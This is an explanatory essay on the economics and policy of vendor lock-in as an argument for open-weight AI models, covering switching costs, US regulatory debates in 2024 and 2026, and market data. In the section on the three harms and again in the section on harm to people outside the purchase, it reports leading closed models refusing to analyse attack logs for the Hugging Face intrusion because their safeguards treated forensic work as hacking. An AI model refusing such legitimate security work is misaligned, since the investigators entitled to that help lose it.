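# The vendor lock-in argument for open-weight AI models

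## What is vendor lock-in, and why would open weights prevent it?

Vendor lock-in occurs when a customer depends on one supplier because leaving would cost more than staying on worse terms. Economists have studied it in many markets, including banking, computer software and razor blades. Businesses, software developers, governments and campaign groups now raise it as a concern about AI, because the companies that make the strongest models mostly sell them only as a service. They propose open-weight models as a remedy, since a customer can download one and keep running it whatever its developer later decides.

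### Weights, closed models and open-weight models

An AI model calculates an output from an input, such as a question. The calculation uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets by training the model on many examples. Anyone with the weights, the accompanying code and enough computing power can run the model.

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, so a customer's software has to send each request through an API (application programming interface) to computers the customer doesn't control. Customers can download the published weights of an open-weight model and run it on machines they own or rent (self-hosting), or pay a hosting company to run it for them.

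The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US agency that held an inquiry into open weights in 2024, identifies three consequences of releasing a model's weights. Users can adapt the model beyond what its developer planned, for instance by fine-tuning it (training it further on their own data). They can run it without sharing their data with the developer, which matters in healthcare and finance. The developer also cannot take the weights back, because people who already have the file can keep sharing it even if a website deletes it.

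Many people call open-weight models "open source", but the Open Source Initiative, whose definition of open-source software is the usual one, requires more than weights. Its definition for AI requires freedom to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. Developers must also supply the complete training code and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. According to its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, volunteers tested the definition on existing models. Pythia and OLMo passed, while Llama 2 and Mixtral failed even though their developers, Meta and Mistral, had released the weights. The terminology is still disputed. *Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) coins "open spectrum AI" to avoid the label "open source", and *Europe and Open Source AI* (2026) calls the definition unsettled.

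For a customer worried about lock-in, a restrictive licence is a bigger problem than missing training data. The customer can run and fine-tune a model without the original data. But some licences let the developer limit how the customer uses and redistributes the weights, even after the customer has its own copy.

### The argument in steps

1. A customer that builds on a closed model takes on switching costs: what it must spend or lose to move to another supplier.
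2. Those costs give the provider power over the price, over how long the model stays available, and over what customers may do with it.
3. Once a customer has downloaded weights, it can keep them, change them and move them from one host to another.
4. So open weights protect customers.
5. So governments should not restrict the release of open weights.

Someone could accept steps 1 to 4, which concern a purchase, and still reject step 5, which is a rule for governments. A person who thinks a particular model would help criminals build weapons could oppose its release while agreeing that release would give software buyers more bargaining power. To reach step 5, the argument also needs the premise that the benefits of release, including protection from lock-in, outweigh the danger it adds. NTIA calls that added danger marginal risk, meaning risk beyond what closed models, other technologies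 such as search engines, and already released weights present.

Careful advocates of open weights accept, as opponents do, that released weights cannot be recalled. Hrant Kostanyan, who works for the AI company Reflection, a signatory of a July 2026 industry letter in favour of open weights, concedes this in the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026) and asks readers to judge how much new capability a release creates. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told the US Congress in 2023 that advanced open-source AI was on a "very dangerous path". Tech Policy Press' *Is Open Source AI Really the Dangerous Path*, which disputes this, sums up the objection as the loss of any power to monitor abuse or revoke access. The difficulty for both sides is that whatever stops a provider from cutting off a hospital also stops it from cutting off a fraudster who has the same file.

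### Three harms, and who worries about which

The power described in step 2 can hurt a customer in three ways. The first is pricing power, which lets the provider charge more or deliver less for the same money. The second is fragility, since an outage, a retired model or a government order at one company can stop every product built on its models, even if the company meant no harm. The third is loss of control over what the model may do. Kostanyan gives an example from July 2026, when Hugging Face, a site that distributes open models, was investigating an intrusion into its systems. Leading closed models refused to analyse the attack logs because their safeguards treated forensic work as hacking, so the investigators used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model.

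These harms need different solutions. A three-year fixed-price contract stops the vendor from raising prices during that time, but it doesn't help in an outage. Keeping a second closed provider on standby helps in an outage, but that provider may well forbid the same uses as the first.

Businesses stress price, bargaining power and control of their sensitive data. Developers stress the work they have put into a particular model. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one participant took a base model's shutdown date as the first sign that fine-tuning was "doomed". Governments stress dependence on foreign companies, which the Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems* proposes to reduce by steering public purchasing towards European open-weight developers. Civil society groups stress who holds power. Mozilla's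 *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* warns that the wrong regulation can concentrate power, and Giandana Gigena (2026), in *Openness in AI development*, written for the digital rights group Access Now, presents openness as a way to give people agency over AI.

### Where switching costs come from

*Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006) attributes switching costs to investments that are specific to a buyer's current seller and that the buyer would have to duplicate for a new one. A company that builds on an AI model makes several such investments.

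The most visible source of lock-in is the prompt, the written instructions that accompany each request. Developers adjust prompts by trial and error, or with software that searches for better wording, until one model performs well. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) took prompts tuned for one model and gave them to another, using 400 questions from a test of reasoning about text. Accuracy fell by 1.4% on average, so the gains did not carry over. Other experiments had better results. *No Loss, No Gain* (2025) moved prompts tuned on DeepSeek-V3 to two other models, where they usually still beat the untuned versions, though by less and with a few failures. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), a prompt tuned for a weaker model raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's score on chess puzzles from 14.49% to 17.59%. A customer who switches models will probably still have a working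 prompt but lose some of the benefit of tuning it. Finding out how much is lost requires expensive testing.

*When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how Verint replaced the model behind its question-answering service, which handles 5.3 million chats a month, mainly for contact-centre staff. The service ran on Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, a closed model nearing retirement; Verint faces such a retirement about every 12 months. The team assembled test questions, had three people grade a sample of answers, and used those grades to correct the errors of an automatic grader. Two candidates, both open-weight models from OpenAI, were ruled out because they could not reliably produce the output format the product needs. The old prompt carried over "surprisingly well", and none of three methods of rewriting it clearly improved the results. The main replacement,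 the open-weight Qwen3-32B, gave more correct answers than the old model at a lower price. Verint could define a right answer fairly clearly, which must have helped. The developers of another application, Tursio, had more trouble. *Prompt Migration* (2025) reports that moving to newer models still took "significant" effort even with a prepared set of tests, and that prompts of a few lines grew to a page.

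Tool interfaces also make switching harder. Software that lets a model search files or call other programs has to follow the provider's conventions, so changing providers means changing code. Even customers who stay with a provider can face this work. OpenAI's *Deprecations* set 26 August 2026 as the end of one such interface, the Assistants API, and directed customers to two others with a migration guide. Customers who kept prompts and tests on OpenAI's platform also had to move them by 30 November 2026, and a customer leaving altogether would have to export past conversations too or do without them.

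A customer that leaves the provider of a closed model cannot take its fine-tuned version with it. The customer may still have its training data, but it never receives the resulting weights, so it must pay to train again elsewhere. Customers that stay can also lose access. OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned versions when it shuts down their base model, and from 6 January 2027 its existing customers can no longer start new fine-tuning jobs on the self-serve platform. A second host can reduce this risk even if the weights are not released. Microsoft, which also sells access to OpenAI's models, announced that from April 2026 it would be the only provider of fine-tuning for GPT-4o, and listed a retirement date about eleven weeks later than OpenAI's.

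Staff also learn how a particular model responds to a given wording and where it tends to fail, and this knowledge is of limited use with another model. Farrell and Klemperer distinguish learning costs of this kind, which a customer who later switches back does not incur again, from transactional costs, which recur with every switch.

### How much can the provider charge?

A simple calculation shows what these costs are worth to a provider. Suppose the best alternative costs c a year, the present model is worth v a year more to the customer because of its quality, moving would cost S once, and the customer is planning T years ahead. Leaving costs cT in fees, vT in lost quality and S for the move. Staying at a yearly price p costs pT. The customer stays as long as pT is no greater than cT + vT + S, and dividing by T gives the most the provider can charge (ignoring interest):

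**p = c + v + S/T**

Suppose c = $400,000, v = $100,000, S = $300,000 and T = 2. The ceiling is then $650,000 a year, of which only $150,000 comes from lock-in. Another $100,000 is payment for a better product, which the provider could charge even if moving were free.

With an open-weight model, several hosting companies can sell access to the same weights, and competition among them can push down c. S also falls for a customer already using the model, because a new host runs the same model and the customer can keep using its prompts, fine-tuned weights and staff knowledge. The table continues the example, again with invented figures.

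| Customer's position | c | v | S/T | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On a closed model; the alternative is another closed model | $400,000 | $100,000 | $150,000 | $650,000 |
| On a closed model; the alternative is a cheaper, weaker open model | $300,000 | $150,000 | $150,000 | $600,000 |
| On the open model; the alternative is another host of the same weights | $300,000 | $0 | $10,000 | $310,000 |

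In the middle row, the customer gains $50,000 a year without moving because it now has a better outside option, meaning the alternative it could turn to. The gain is smaller than the fall in c because the open model is also weaker, which raises v. The customer in the bottom row saves much more but gives up $150,000 a year of quality. After accounting for that loss, it is $140,000 better off than the customer paying the $600,000 ceiling, entirely because moving costs less. Only a customer that chose the open model at the start gets this benefit, since one already on the closed model must first spend the $300,000. For a customer that hosts the model itself, c also has to include hardware and staff.

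When a provider retires a closed model, customers have to test a replacement whichever supplier they choose, as Verint did when its model neared retirement. S may then be small, because it is only the extra cost of going to a rival instead of to the provider's own successor model. Frequent retirements make customers' products more fragile, but they also give customers regular opportunities to leave.

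### Competition before lock-in

Economists' standard reply to complaints about lock-in is that suppliers compete to capture customers who will be profitable later, so the customer is compensated in advance. In Farrell and Klemperer's simplest model, two identical firms sell to one customer over two periods and cannot promise future prices. In the second period, the firm that won the customer charges its cost plus the switching cost. Both firms foresee this, so they bid the first-period price down to cost minus the switching cost. If serving the customer costs $400,000 a period and switching costs $300,000, the customer pays $100,000 and then $700,000. The $800,000 total is what it would have paid if switching were free. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, calls the first price a "bargain" and the second a "rip-off". A high price after lock-in or a cheap introductory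 offer therefore proves little by itself.

Both works argue that the outcome is seldom so neat. Firms may spend the expected profit on marketing instead of discounts. Very low opening prices can attract buyers who leave as soon as the offer ends. Even when low early prices make up for high later ones, customers buy too much while the product is cheap and too little afterwards. And where a firm must charge old and new customers the same price, as with a published price list, a large supplier has reason to keep that price high and profit from its existing customers. Farrell and Klemperer conclude that switching costs probably raise prices on balance. This conclusion rests mostly on theory. Klemperer finds little convincing evidence from real markets, and limited laboratory evidence that switching costs raise profits.

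The reply also answers concerns about fragility and loss of control less well than concerns about high prices. Farrell and Klemperer point out that a supplier can exploit captive customers through poor quality as easily as through high prices, so fixing the price in a contract does not solve the problem if the contract cannot also fix quality. An AI customer would need terms covering uptime, changes in the model's behaviour, permitted uses and retirement dates for years ahead. An early discount might pay a company for taking those risks, but it does not help the people who rely on the company's service if that service stops.

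Farrell and Klemperer mention that a supplier can reassure wary buyers by licensing a second source, a competitor to which customers could move at no cost. Publishing a model's weights under a permissive licence does this on a larger scale, since any firm with enough computing power can become the second source. That gives some developers a commercial reason to release weights without government prompting. On policy, the two economists cautiously favour compatibility and are particularly suspicious of firms that choose avoidable incompatibility. By that test, a provider that will not let customers export their fine-tuned models looks worse than one whose model responds differently to the same prompt. Common interfaces or export rights would serve the policy as well as open weights.

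## How has the argument been used in decisions on restricting open models?

US officials considered restricting open-weight models in 2024 and again in 2026. Both times, companies and campaign groups told them that open weights protect customers from depending on a few suppliers. In 2024 the agency in charge accepted a cautious version of this claim but based its decision on other grounds. In 2026 even Anthropic, the best-known company to stay out of the campaign for open weights, agreed that customers benefit from them, and the dispute was over the danger to everyone else.

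### The 2024 inquiry

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order requiring the Secretary of Commerce to consult the public about "dual-use foundation models" with widely available weights, and to report on their risks, their benefits and possible rules. The order defined dual-use foundation models as general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters (in practice, weights) that are good, or could easily be modified to be good, at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons.

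NTIA raised competition in the request for comment that opened its consultation in February 2024, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). It suggested that small firms could compete by adjusting models that large developers had paid to train, but warned that cheap fine-tuning would also give malicious users an opportunity. It asked how the risks of open weights compare with those of closed models, and how long open models take to catch up. NTIA accepted comments until 27 March and later reported receiving 332, while Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA's AI Open Model Weights RFC* gives the figure as 362.

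### What commenters said about dependence

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024) made the lock-in argument most directly. It wrote that "vendor lock-in" increases when a customer fine-tunes a closed model through an API and cannot take the result to another provider or cloud. With an open model, the customer can change hosts. Firms that build on AI models also complained to CDT in interviews that frequent changes to closed APIs, versions and terms made it hard to keep their products stable.

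Mozilla's comment, which NTIA later quoted, made the same case about switching costs and added that lock-in affects public bodies as well as companies. Mozilla and CDT also organised a joint letter, *Openness and Transparency in AI Provide Significant Benefits for Society* (2024), which 21 other organisations and 24 academics signed. The letter did not mention lock-in. It argued more broadly that open models make it easier for start-ups and small businesses to build AI products, and it asked the government to base policy on clear evidence of marginal risk. At this stage, it seems that mainly specialists used the lock-in argument.

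Other commenters wrote about new suppliers entering the market. This bears on CDT's point about customers leaving a supplier, since they can only leave if there is another supplier to switch to. IBM told NTIA that open models spare firms steep upfront costs. Engine, which represents start-ups, agreed but warned that licence restrictions could make the models less useful.

Garcia, Bergmayer and Phillips (2024), in *Comments of Public Knowledge*, cited a 1956 antitrust settlement as a precedent. It required the Bell telephone company to license its 7,820 patents to competitors free of charge, and small and young companies used them to develop new products. The parallel is loose because the settlement also barred Bell from every industry except telecommunications, so Bell could not compete with many of the firms that used its patents, whereas an AI developer that publishes weights can compete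 with the firms that use them. Garcia and colleagues also mention in a footnote research suggesting that compulsory licensing does not work where a dominant firm has other ways to shut out rivals.

The American Civil Liberties Union and three other groups argued that open models bring competition only if someone has the computing power to host them at the scale needed for success (ACLU, 2024). A handful of cloud companies do most of the hosting, and the largest sell closed models of their own. Nothing requires them to host open models, and they could make rival models harder or more expensive to use. The groups also warned that a developer may stop releasing models once it has benefited from other people's improvements.

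Rishi Bommasani and other researchers expected open weights to increase competition among products built on AI models, but not among suppliers of computing and specialised chips. RAND, a research organisation, thought the outcome would depend on how open models compared with closed ones in performance and development cost, and on whether small companies could adapt and run them as cheaply as large ones. Neither view contradicts CDT's. A customer with the weights can change hosts, but that ability is worth less if there are only three hosts and all of them would prefer to sell other products.

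### What NTIA concluded

NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (July 2024) found that open weights can lower the barriers to entering markets for AI products. They can also help start-ups compete with established companies, which might otherwise cut off API access for a start-up that threatens them. The passage's only mention of switching costs is the phrase "potentially reducing switching costs".

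The endnote to those words makes a much stronger claim. After quoting Mozilla, the only commenter it cites on the point, NTIA itself says that open models let companies switch between base models "seamlessly" and "without added costs", and that a company that has built on a closed API cannot move without rebuilding its entire product. Both statements go too far, and the "potentially" in the main text is easier to defend. Verint moved its question-answering service from a closed model to an open one without rebuilding it, though it had to do a lot of testing and would have to test again before moving to a different open model. Open weights do make it cheap to move the same model to another host.

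But NTIA also thought open weights were unlikely to have much effect on the industry that makes the most advanced models, because few organisations can afford the computing power. Meta expected to spend over $7 billion on AI chips in 2024, while planners had requested $2.6 billion over six years for a national research resource. Open weights might even create a false appearance of competition, with many models and products available while a few companies still control most of the computing power and skilled staff.

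NTIA recommended that the government not restrict open weights for the time being, but collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and keep the option of restricting some future models. The main reason was that the evidence of marginal risk was too limited to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. NTIA wrote that no current model, open or closed, gave users more help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons than they could already find on the internet. It called the added risk of cyberattacks unclear. These judgements concerned the models of mid-2024, and NTIA said that little could be learned about later ones from such evidence.

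NTIA counted competition among the benefits of open weights, but lock-in played little part in its reasoning. It listed the drawbacks of restricting weights as lost transparency, slower research, investment moving abroad and a possible conflict with free-speech law, but not switching costs. Its four words about switching costs elsewhere probably would not have prevented restrictions if it had found strong evidence of danger. Mozilla's *NTIA Affirms the Importance of Openness in AI* (2024) welcomed the result while accepting that open weights alone would not bring lasting competition.

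### The July 2026 letter

The question came up again when the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 came close to the best US models at a fraction of the cost. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the Trump administration weighed measures including sanctions on Chinese labs over alleged theft through distillation (training one model on another's outputs). Some officials were also reportedly considering banning US companies from using Chinese open-weight models.

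Twenty-five companies and other organisations published an open letter against restrictions, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), on 24 July 2026. Lock-in now had its own paragraph. The signatories wrote that customers want protection from being "locked into a single provider" and from losing what they have learned and built with AI. They argued that open weights help because an organisation keeps control of its data and can adapt a model and run it wherever it likes.

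The letter never mentions China, although Chinese models had set off the dispute. Its argument about customers still applies to those models. A good, cheap open model gives a US company an alternative to its vendor no matter who trained it, and a ban on using the model would remove that alternative.

The list of signatories grew quickly, so published totals differ. PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter* (2026) reported 77. The software developer Simon Willison counted 235 on 2 August in *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Microsoft's copy of the letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), gives more than 270 as of 3 August. Google and OpenAI abstained at first but signed within days. Microsoft's list includes both companies and Amazon, but not Anthropic.

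Many of the signatories stand to make money from open weights. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who trains or runs a model. Meta, Mistral and Reflection develop open models, and Together AI, Fireworks AI and Baseten host them. Microsoft, Amazon and Google rent out the computers that run them. In 2023 reporters asked Microsoft why it would support an open Meta model that might hurt its partner OpenAI. A spokesperson replied that offering a choice of models would help Microsoft remain the "go-to cloud platform for AI work", according to a Reuters story that NTIA quotes. A cloud company can sincerely oppose lock-in to a model while hoping customers stay with its cloud. Signatures from companies that mostly buy AI, such as Comcast, Spotify and Uber, are better evidence that customers care about lock-in, though signing required very little of them.

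European companies signed too, including Mistral, SAP, Siemens and Nokia, even though the letter is about "American sovereignty". European advocates of AI sovereignty make much the same argument with the United States as the foreign power. They fear that an American company or the American government could cut off a service European institutions rely on. Downloaded weights would protect a German hospital from such a cutoff, even if the weights came from California. Sovereignty arguments therefore support open weights more clearly than they support buying from a domestic developer, which some governments want to encourage for industrial reasons.

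### Anthropic's answer

Three days after the letter, Amodei (2026) denied in *Our position on open-weights models* that Anthropic had ever sought a ban. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He agreed with the signatories that open weights give customers greater control and strengthen competition "at least for some use cases". He wrote that banning US businesses from using open-weight models would do nothing about criminals and would protect US AI companies from competition.

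Critics, including the White House adviser David Sacks, had accused Anthropic of using safety to defend its business. Mozilla (2024) had earlier made a similar charge against closed companies, writing that their warnings about misuse hid "a clear agenda to stifle competition". Anthropic does have a commercial interest in open rivals being weaker, and Nvidia has one in their being stronger. But Amodei rejects a ban, the measure that would help Anthropic most directly, so his post is harder to dismiss as self-interested than a call for a ban would have been.

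Amodei asked for three other measures: tighter controls on chips going to China, a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Two of these could still affect what alternatives customers have. By his account, distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of the US frontier, so stopping it would probably leave customers with weaker open alternatives. The letter's signatories defended distillation as a normal technique, although they too wanted legal action against unlawful copying. Safety tests would restrict release if developers could not publish models that fail, but Amodei does not say what should happen to those models.

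When he wrote, the administration was still deciding what to do about Chinese models. In June it had issued its first export-control order aimed at specific AI models. The order applied to closed models and led Anthropic to switch off two of them worldwide. Anthropic objected that other companies' models had the same capability. The Next Web pointed out that supporters of open weights were making the same argument a month later, that a restriction takes a capability away only from people who obey the rules.

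### Harm to people outside the purchase

The main objection to citing lock-in as a reason to release model weights is that customers benefit while other people may be harmed. According to NTIA, someone who has the weights can remove a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it and then pass on the altered version, and the developer can neither see this nor stop it. Users also get around the safeguards of closed models, but a closed provider can at least check requests and improve its defences.

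According to NTIA, people were already using open models by 2024 to make sexual images of children and nonconsensual intimate images of adults. The victims did not choose the software supplier, so an argument based only on benefits to customers leaves them out. The models were also far smaller than those in the executive order, so a rule limited to the largest models would not have covered them.

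The signatories of the 2026 letter reply that closed models are not safe either, because they can be breached or misused and because relying on a few of them creates "single points of failure". The law firm Mishcon de Reya makes a similar point about the July intrusion at Hugging Face in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*. It connects the intrusion to models that OpenAI was running against an internal cybersecurity benchmark, and stresses that no open weights were involved. These risks are a good reason to regulate closed models and keep alternatives to them, but a weaker reason to release a dangerous model. NTIA, which recommended against restrictions, also wrote that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open one.

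A second reply is that defenders need models as capable as those of attackers. Hugging Face's investigators had this problem when closed models refused to analyse the attack logs. Amodei doubts that wide access favours defenders in general. In biology, for example, he fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while producing and distributing a defence would take years. The reply is much stronger in cybersecurity, where defenders can often fix a flaw once they find it.

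Supporters of openness often add that public scrutiny makes software safer. CDT qualified this claim in 2024. If researchers find a dangerous behaviour in an open model and the developer releases a corrected version, criminals can keep using the old one, and may prefer it because it still has the dangerous ability. This problem doesn't really arise with ordinary software, since a criminal gains nothing by running an insecure web browser.

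The remaining reply concerns the remedy. The signatories of the 2024 joint letter wanted officials to enforce particular laws against particular harms. They also cited checks further along the chain from model to harm, such as screening customers who order biological sequences. This approach protects buyers of AI from losing useful models because of what a few people might do with them. The 2026 signatories asked for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", but nobody can recall the weights once a harm has been demonstrated. NTIA itself expected that evidence of a serious risk might appear only after release. Amodei proposes the obvious solution, which is to test models before release.

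### Do customers need the most capable weights?

If customers could escape lock-in with models that add little danger, governments could restrict the few most dangerous releases without hurting buyers much. The signatories of the 2026 letter themselves give this idea some support by advising organisations to keep the most powerful models for the hardest problems and use efficient, specialised ones for everything else. CDT quotes a Dell executive who had heard customers ask why they were paying for a very large model with little knowledge of their business when a smaller open one might be enough for looking up information.

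In the earlier pricing example, which uses invented figures, an open model is "good enough" to lower the most a customer could pay for a closed model if the closed model's better quality is worth less than $200,000 a year. The customer could pay up to $650,000 a year if its best alternative was another closed model. With an open alternative costing $300,000 a year and switching costs of $150,000 a year, the ceiling is $450,000 plus the yearly value of the closed model's better quality. If that value is more than $200,000, the other closed model is the customer's best alternative, and the open one doesn't affect the price.

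An open model can be clearly worse than the best closed one and still protect the buyer. A backup for outages can be weaker still, because it only has to do the job tolerably until the main service returns. Control over use is different, because a security team that closed providers have refused to serve needs an open model that is good at the very task those providers consider dangerous. Attackers want the same capability, so no threshold can make it available to the security team while keeping it from them.

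Customers who have already downloaded an open model keep it whatever the government does next, but its value as an alternative declines as closed models improve. If a rule permanently barred open models above today's level of ability, buyers' alternatives would fall further behind each year, until the gap in the example passed $200,000. NTIA's test of marginal risk avoids some of this because it compares a new model with what people can already get, so the permitted level rises over time. This helps little with the worst dangers, because help with making a pandemic virus does not become acceptable when closed models improve.

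Two proposals are meant to give customers what they need from open models while avoiding the dangers of release. RAND suggested structured access, in which a developer gives chosen users more access than the public gets. This could suit researchers well, but the developer would still decide who may have the model, and so would keep much of the power that customers were trying to escape. The second proposal is to weaken a model's dangerous abilities before publishing the weights. NTIA wrote in 2024 that experts had a limited understanding of how well such safeguards work, and Amodei described newer research on training models in separable modules as promising. If this approach succeeds, a bank or a call centre could have a strong open model that does everything it wants but is of no use to someone making a weapon.

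## Are customers of closed AI providers locked in?

Customers pay much more for closed models than for open ones, and they seldom switch providers. Lock-in could explain both facts, but so could a preference for the product, and nobody has yet separated the two explanations. The evidence on fragility and loss of control is clearer. Providers and governments have sometimes cut customers off at short notice, but in most of these cases the customers would have lost the model even if switching had been free.

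### The price of closed models

The best-known evidence on price comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to hundreds of AI models through a single interface. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) matches OpenRouter's daily prices and usage from May to September 2025 with the models' test scores. Closed models accounted for about 80% of the tokens (the word fragments by which providers measure and bill text) and about 96% of the revenue. Open models scored about 90% as high as closed models on a test of PhD-level science questions and cost far less.

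How much less open models cost depends on how the average is calculated. Nagle and Yue report average prices for summer 2025 of $1.86 per million tokens for closed models and $0.23 for open ones, a ratio of about eight. They also write that closed models cost six times as much, and Eastwood's MIT Sloan article *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?* repeats both figures as if they matched. The sixfold figure comes from a separate calculation, in which open models cost on average 15.66% as much as closed ones over the weeks from May to September.

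Nagle and Yue also estimated that customers worldwide could save about $25 billion a year. For each closed model in use in a given week, they looked for an open model that was both cheaper and better on a test, and assumed that all the usage moved to it. Qwen 235B, for example, beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 by 75% to 67% on the science questions and cost $0.18 per million tokens instead of $2.00. They calculated that these switches would have cut spending on OpenRouter by about 70%, and applied that percentage to a world market of $35.1 billion.

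That market size looks too high. Nagle and Yue projected it from a mid-2025 estimate by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures (2025). In December, Menlo estimated in *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025) that spending on model APIs for the whole year was only $12.5 billion. Using that figure, the saving would be about $9 billion, though Menlo leaves out some of what cloud companies earn from running models. The savings estimate also ignores the cost of switching, as Eastwood points out. Nagle and Yue concede that customers could get some of the saving by moving to newer, cheaper closed models, which would leave them dependent on closed providers.

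### What the extra money buys

Lock-in should be weak on OpenRouter because its customers reach every model through the same interface. They can change models without rewriting much code, although they still have to retest their prompts. The switching cost S is therefore small in the earlier formula for the most a provider can charge, so a large premium has to come mainly from v, the extra value that customers see in the closed model, whether or not they are right.

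Nagle and Yue found that open models got 63% to 88% less use than closed ones with similar prices and test scores. They list ten possible reasons but cannot say how much each matters. The reasons include switching costs, differences in qualities that tests don't measure, such as reliability, and buyers' wish to have an established company to hold responsible if something goes wrong. Some buyers also believe that using an open model exposes their private data to the public, which is false if they run it on their own machines. Lower switching costs would not help a company that pays extra because of this belief, since what it lacks is accurate information.

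Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, treats the same premium as a sign of switching costs, but also describes substitution on OpenRouter as "relatively frictionless". These views are hard to reconcile. Taboga's examples of switching costs are more convincing for customers outside OpenRouter. A company that uses a coding agent such as Claude Code connects it to its own software and sets up permissions and passwords, and would have to redo much of this work to switch to a rival.

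Customers who switch API providers partway through a conversation lose a large discount, which providers give on text they have recently processed and still hold in a cache. *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (2026) tested moving a long conversation from a DeepSeek service to a Qwen one. The first request to Qwen cost about 13 times as much as another request to DeepSeek when the conversation was 10,000 tokens long, and about 26 times as much at 200,000 tokens, even though Qwen was over 40% cheaper for text that neither had cached. The customer would start getting a discount from Qwen with the next request. The lost discount is therefore a good reason to finish a conversation before switching, but it can't keep a customer with one provider for years.

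Since 2025 OpenRouter's traffic has moved heavily away from the leading closed models, as Taboga's estimates show.

| Week beginning | All traffic (trillion tokens) | Closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (trillion tokens) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

The investor Tunguz likewise put open-weight models at 69% of OpenRouter's traffic in June 2026. Some customers did leave closed providers. Taboga cites the start-up Lindy, which reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. But the four companies' traffic nearly tripled between January and July 2026, and their share fell because they won only about 17% of the growth. That could happen even if every existing customer stayed and new projects went to open models. This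 is roughly the pattern to expect if moving an existing project to an open model were harder than starting a new one there.

### How often customers move

Menlo surveyed 150 technical decision-makers in mid-2025. Over the previous year, 11% had changed vendor, 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same vendor, and 23% had not changed models. Menlo calls switching "relatively easy, but increasingly rare" and says buyers choose on performance more than price. One respondent had tried open models first and found they "couldn't keep up". The 89% who stayed with their vendor could include both locked-in and satisfied customers.

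Companies more often add a provider than replace one. SaaStr's *Who's winning enterprise AI now* reports an Enterprise Technology Research survey of about 500 respondents, in which the share of firms using Claude rose from 21% to 48% in the year to March 2026. OpenAI's share fell only from 62% to 56% in the last six months of that period, so many of Claude's new customers must have kept OpenAI too. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (Costa, 2026) cites a survey in which 81% of large companies were testing or using at least three model families. Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers, began with OpenAI alone and added Anthropic and Google after finding in its own tests that different models were best at different legal tasks.

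A company that uses several providers may still find it hard to do without one of them. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, examined which models companies used on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The share of companies using a single model in a given month fell from over 75% in mid-2023 to just over 50% in mid-2025. But most of the others still put over 90% of their usage on one model, which suggests they were mainly experimenting with the rest. These figures are for models rather than providers, and most of the models were OpenAI's, so a company using two models could still depend entirely on OpenAI.

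Closed AI providers have made cheap opening offers, but it is harder to find the later price rises one might expect if they were exploiting captive customers. In August 2025 the US government licensed ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for its agencies at $1, $1 and $0.47 per agency, according to Costa. Demirer and colleagues report that most closed models stay at their launch price, and that a new version often costs about the same as the one it replaces. The lowest price of GPT-4-level performance, from any supplier, fell about a thousandfold in two years.

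Steady prices do not prove that competition is strong, though. Computing gets cheaper, so a provider that never cuts the price of an old model may earn a growing profit from customers who stay on it. Farrell and Klemperer's theory also predicts that a large supplier with a single price list will charge high prices. A second seller of a closed model adds little price competition. Nagle and Yue found that Anthropic, Amazon and Google sold Claude Sonnet 4 at identical prices, whereas hosts of the same open model often undercut one another.

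The price evidence shows that closed providers can charge much more than a comparable open model costs. Lock-in probably explains part of this gap for companies with fine-tuned models or agents built deep into their software. For OpenRouter's customers, it looks like a minor cause, less important than quality, trust and habit.

### Three companies with 88% of the market

Kostanyan argues in a World Economic Forum article that three providers, with roughly 88% of US companies' API use, have "substantial power to set prices". The figure comes from Menlo's December 2025 report. For the report, Tully and colleagues surveyed 495 US decision-makers about how they divided their work among models, weighted the answers by company size and checked the result against published accounts. They estimated Anthropic's share at 40%, OpenAI's at 27% and Google's at 21%.

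Menlo ranks Anthropic first and is an investor in it. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race* reports a survey by Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, that put OpenAI first with about 56% of spending. Costa notes that the surveys differ as one would expect given who paid for them, though they also measured different things. Both show the same three companies dominating, so the three companies' combined 88% is more trustworthy than their order. Kostanyan, whose employer develops open models, has a stake in the total rather than the order.

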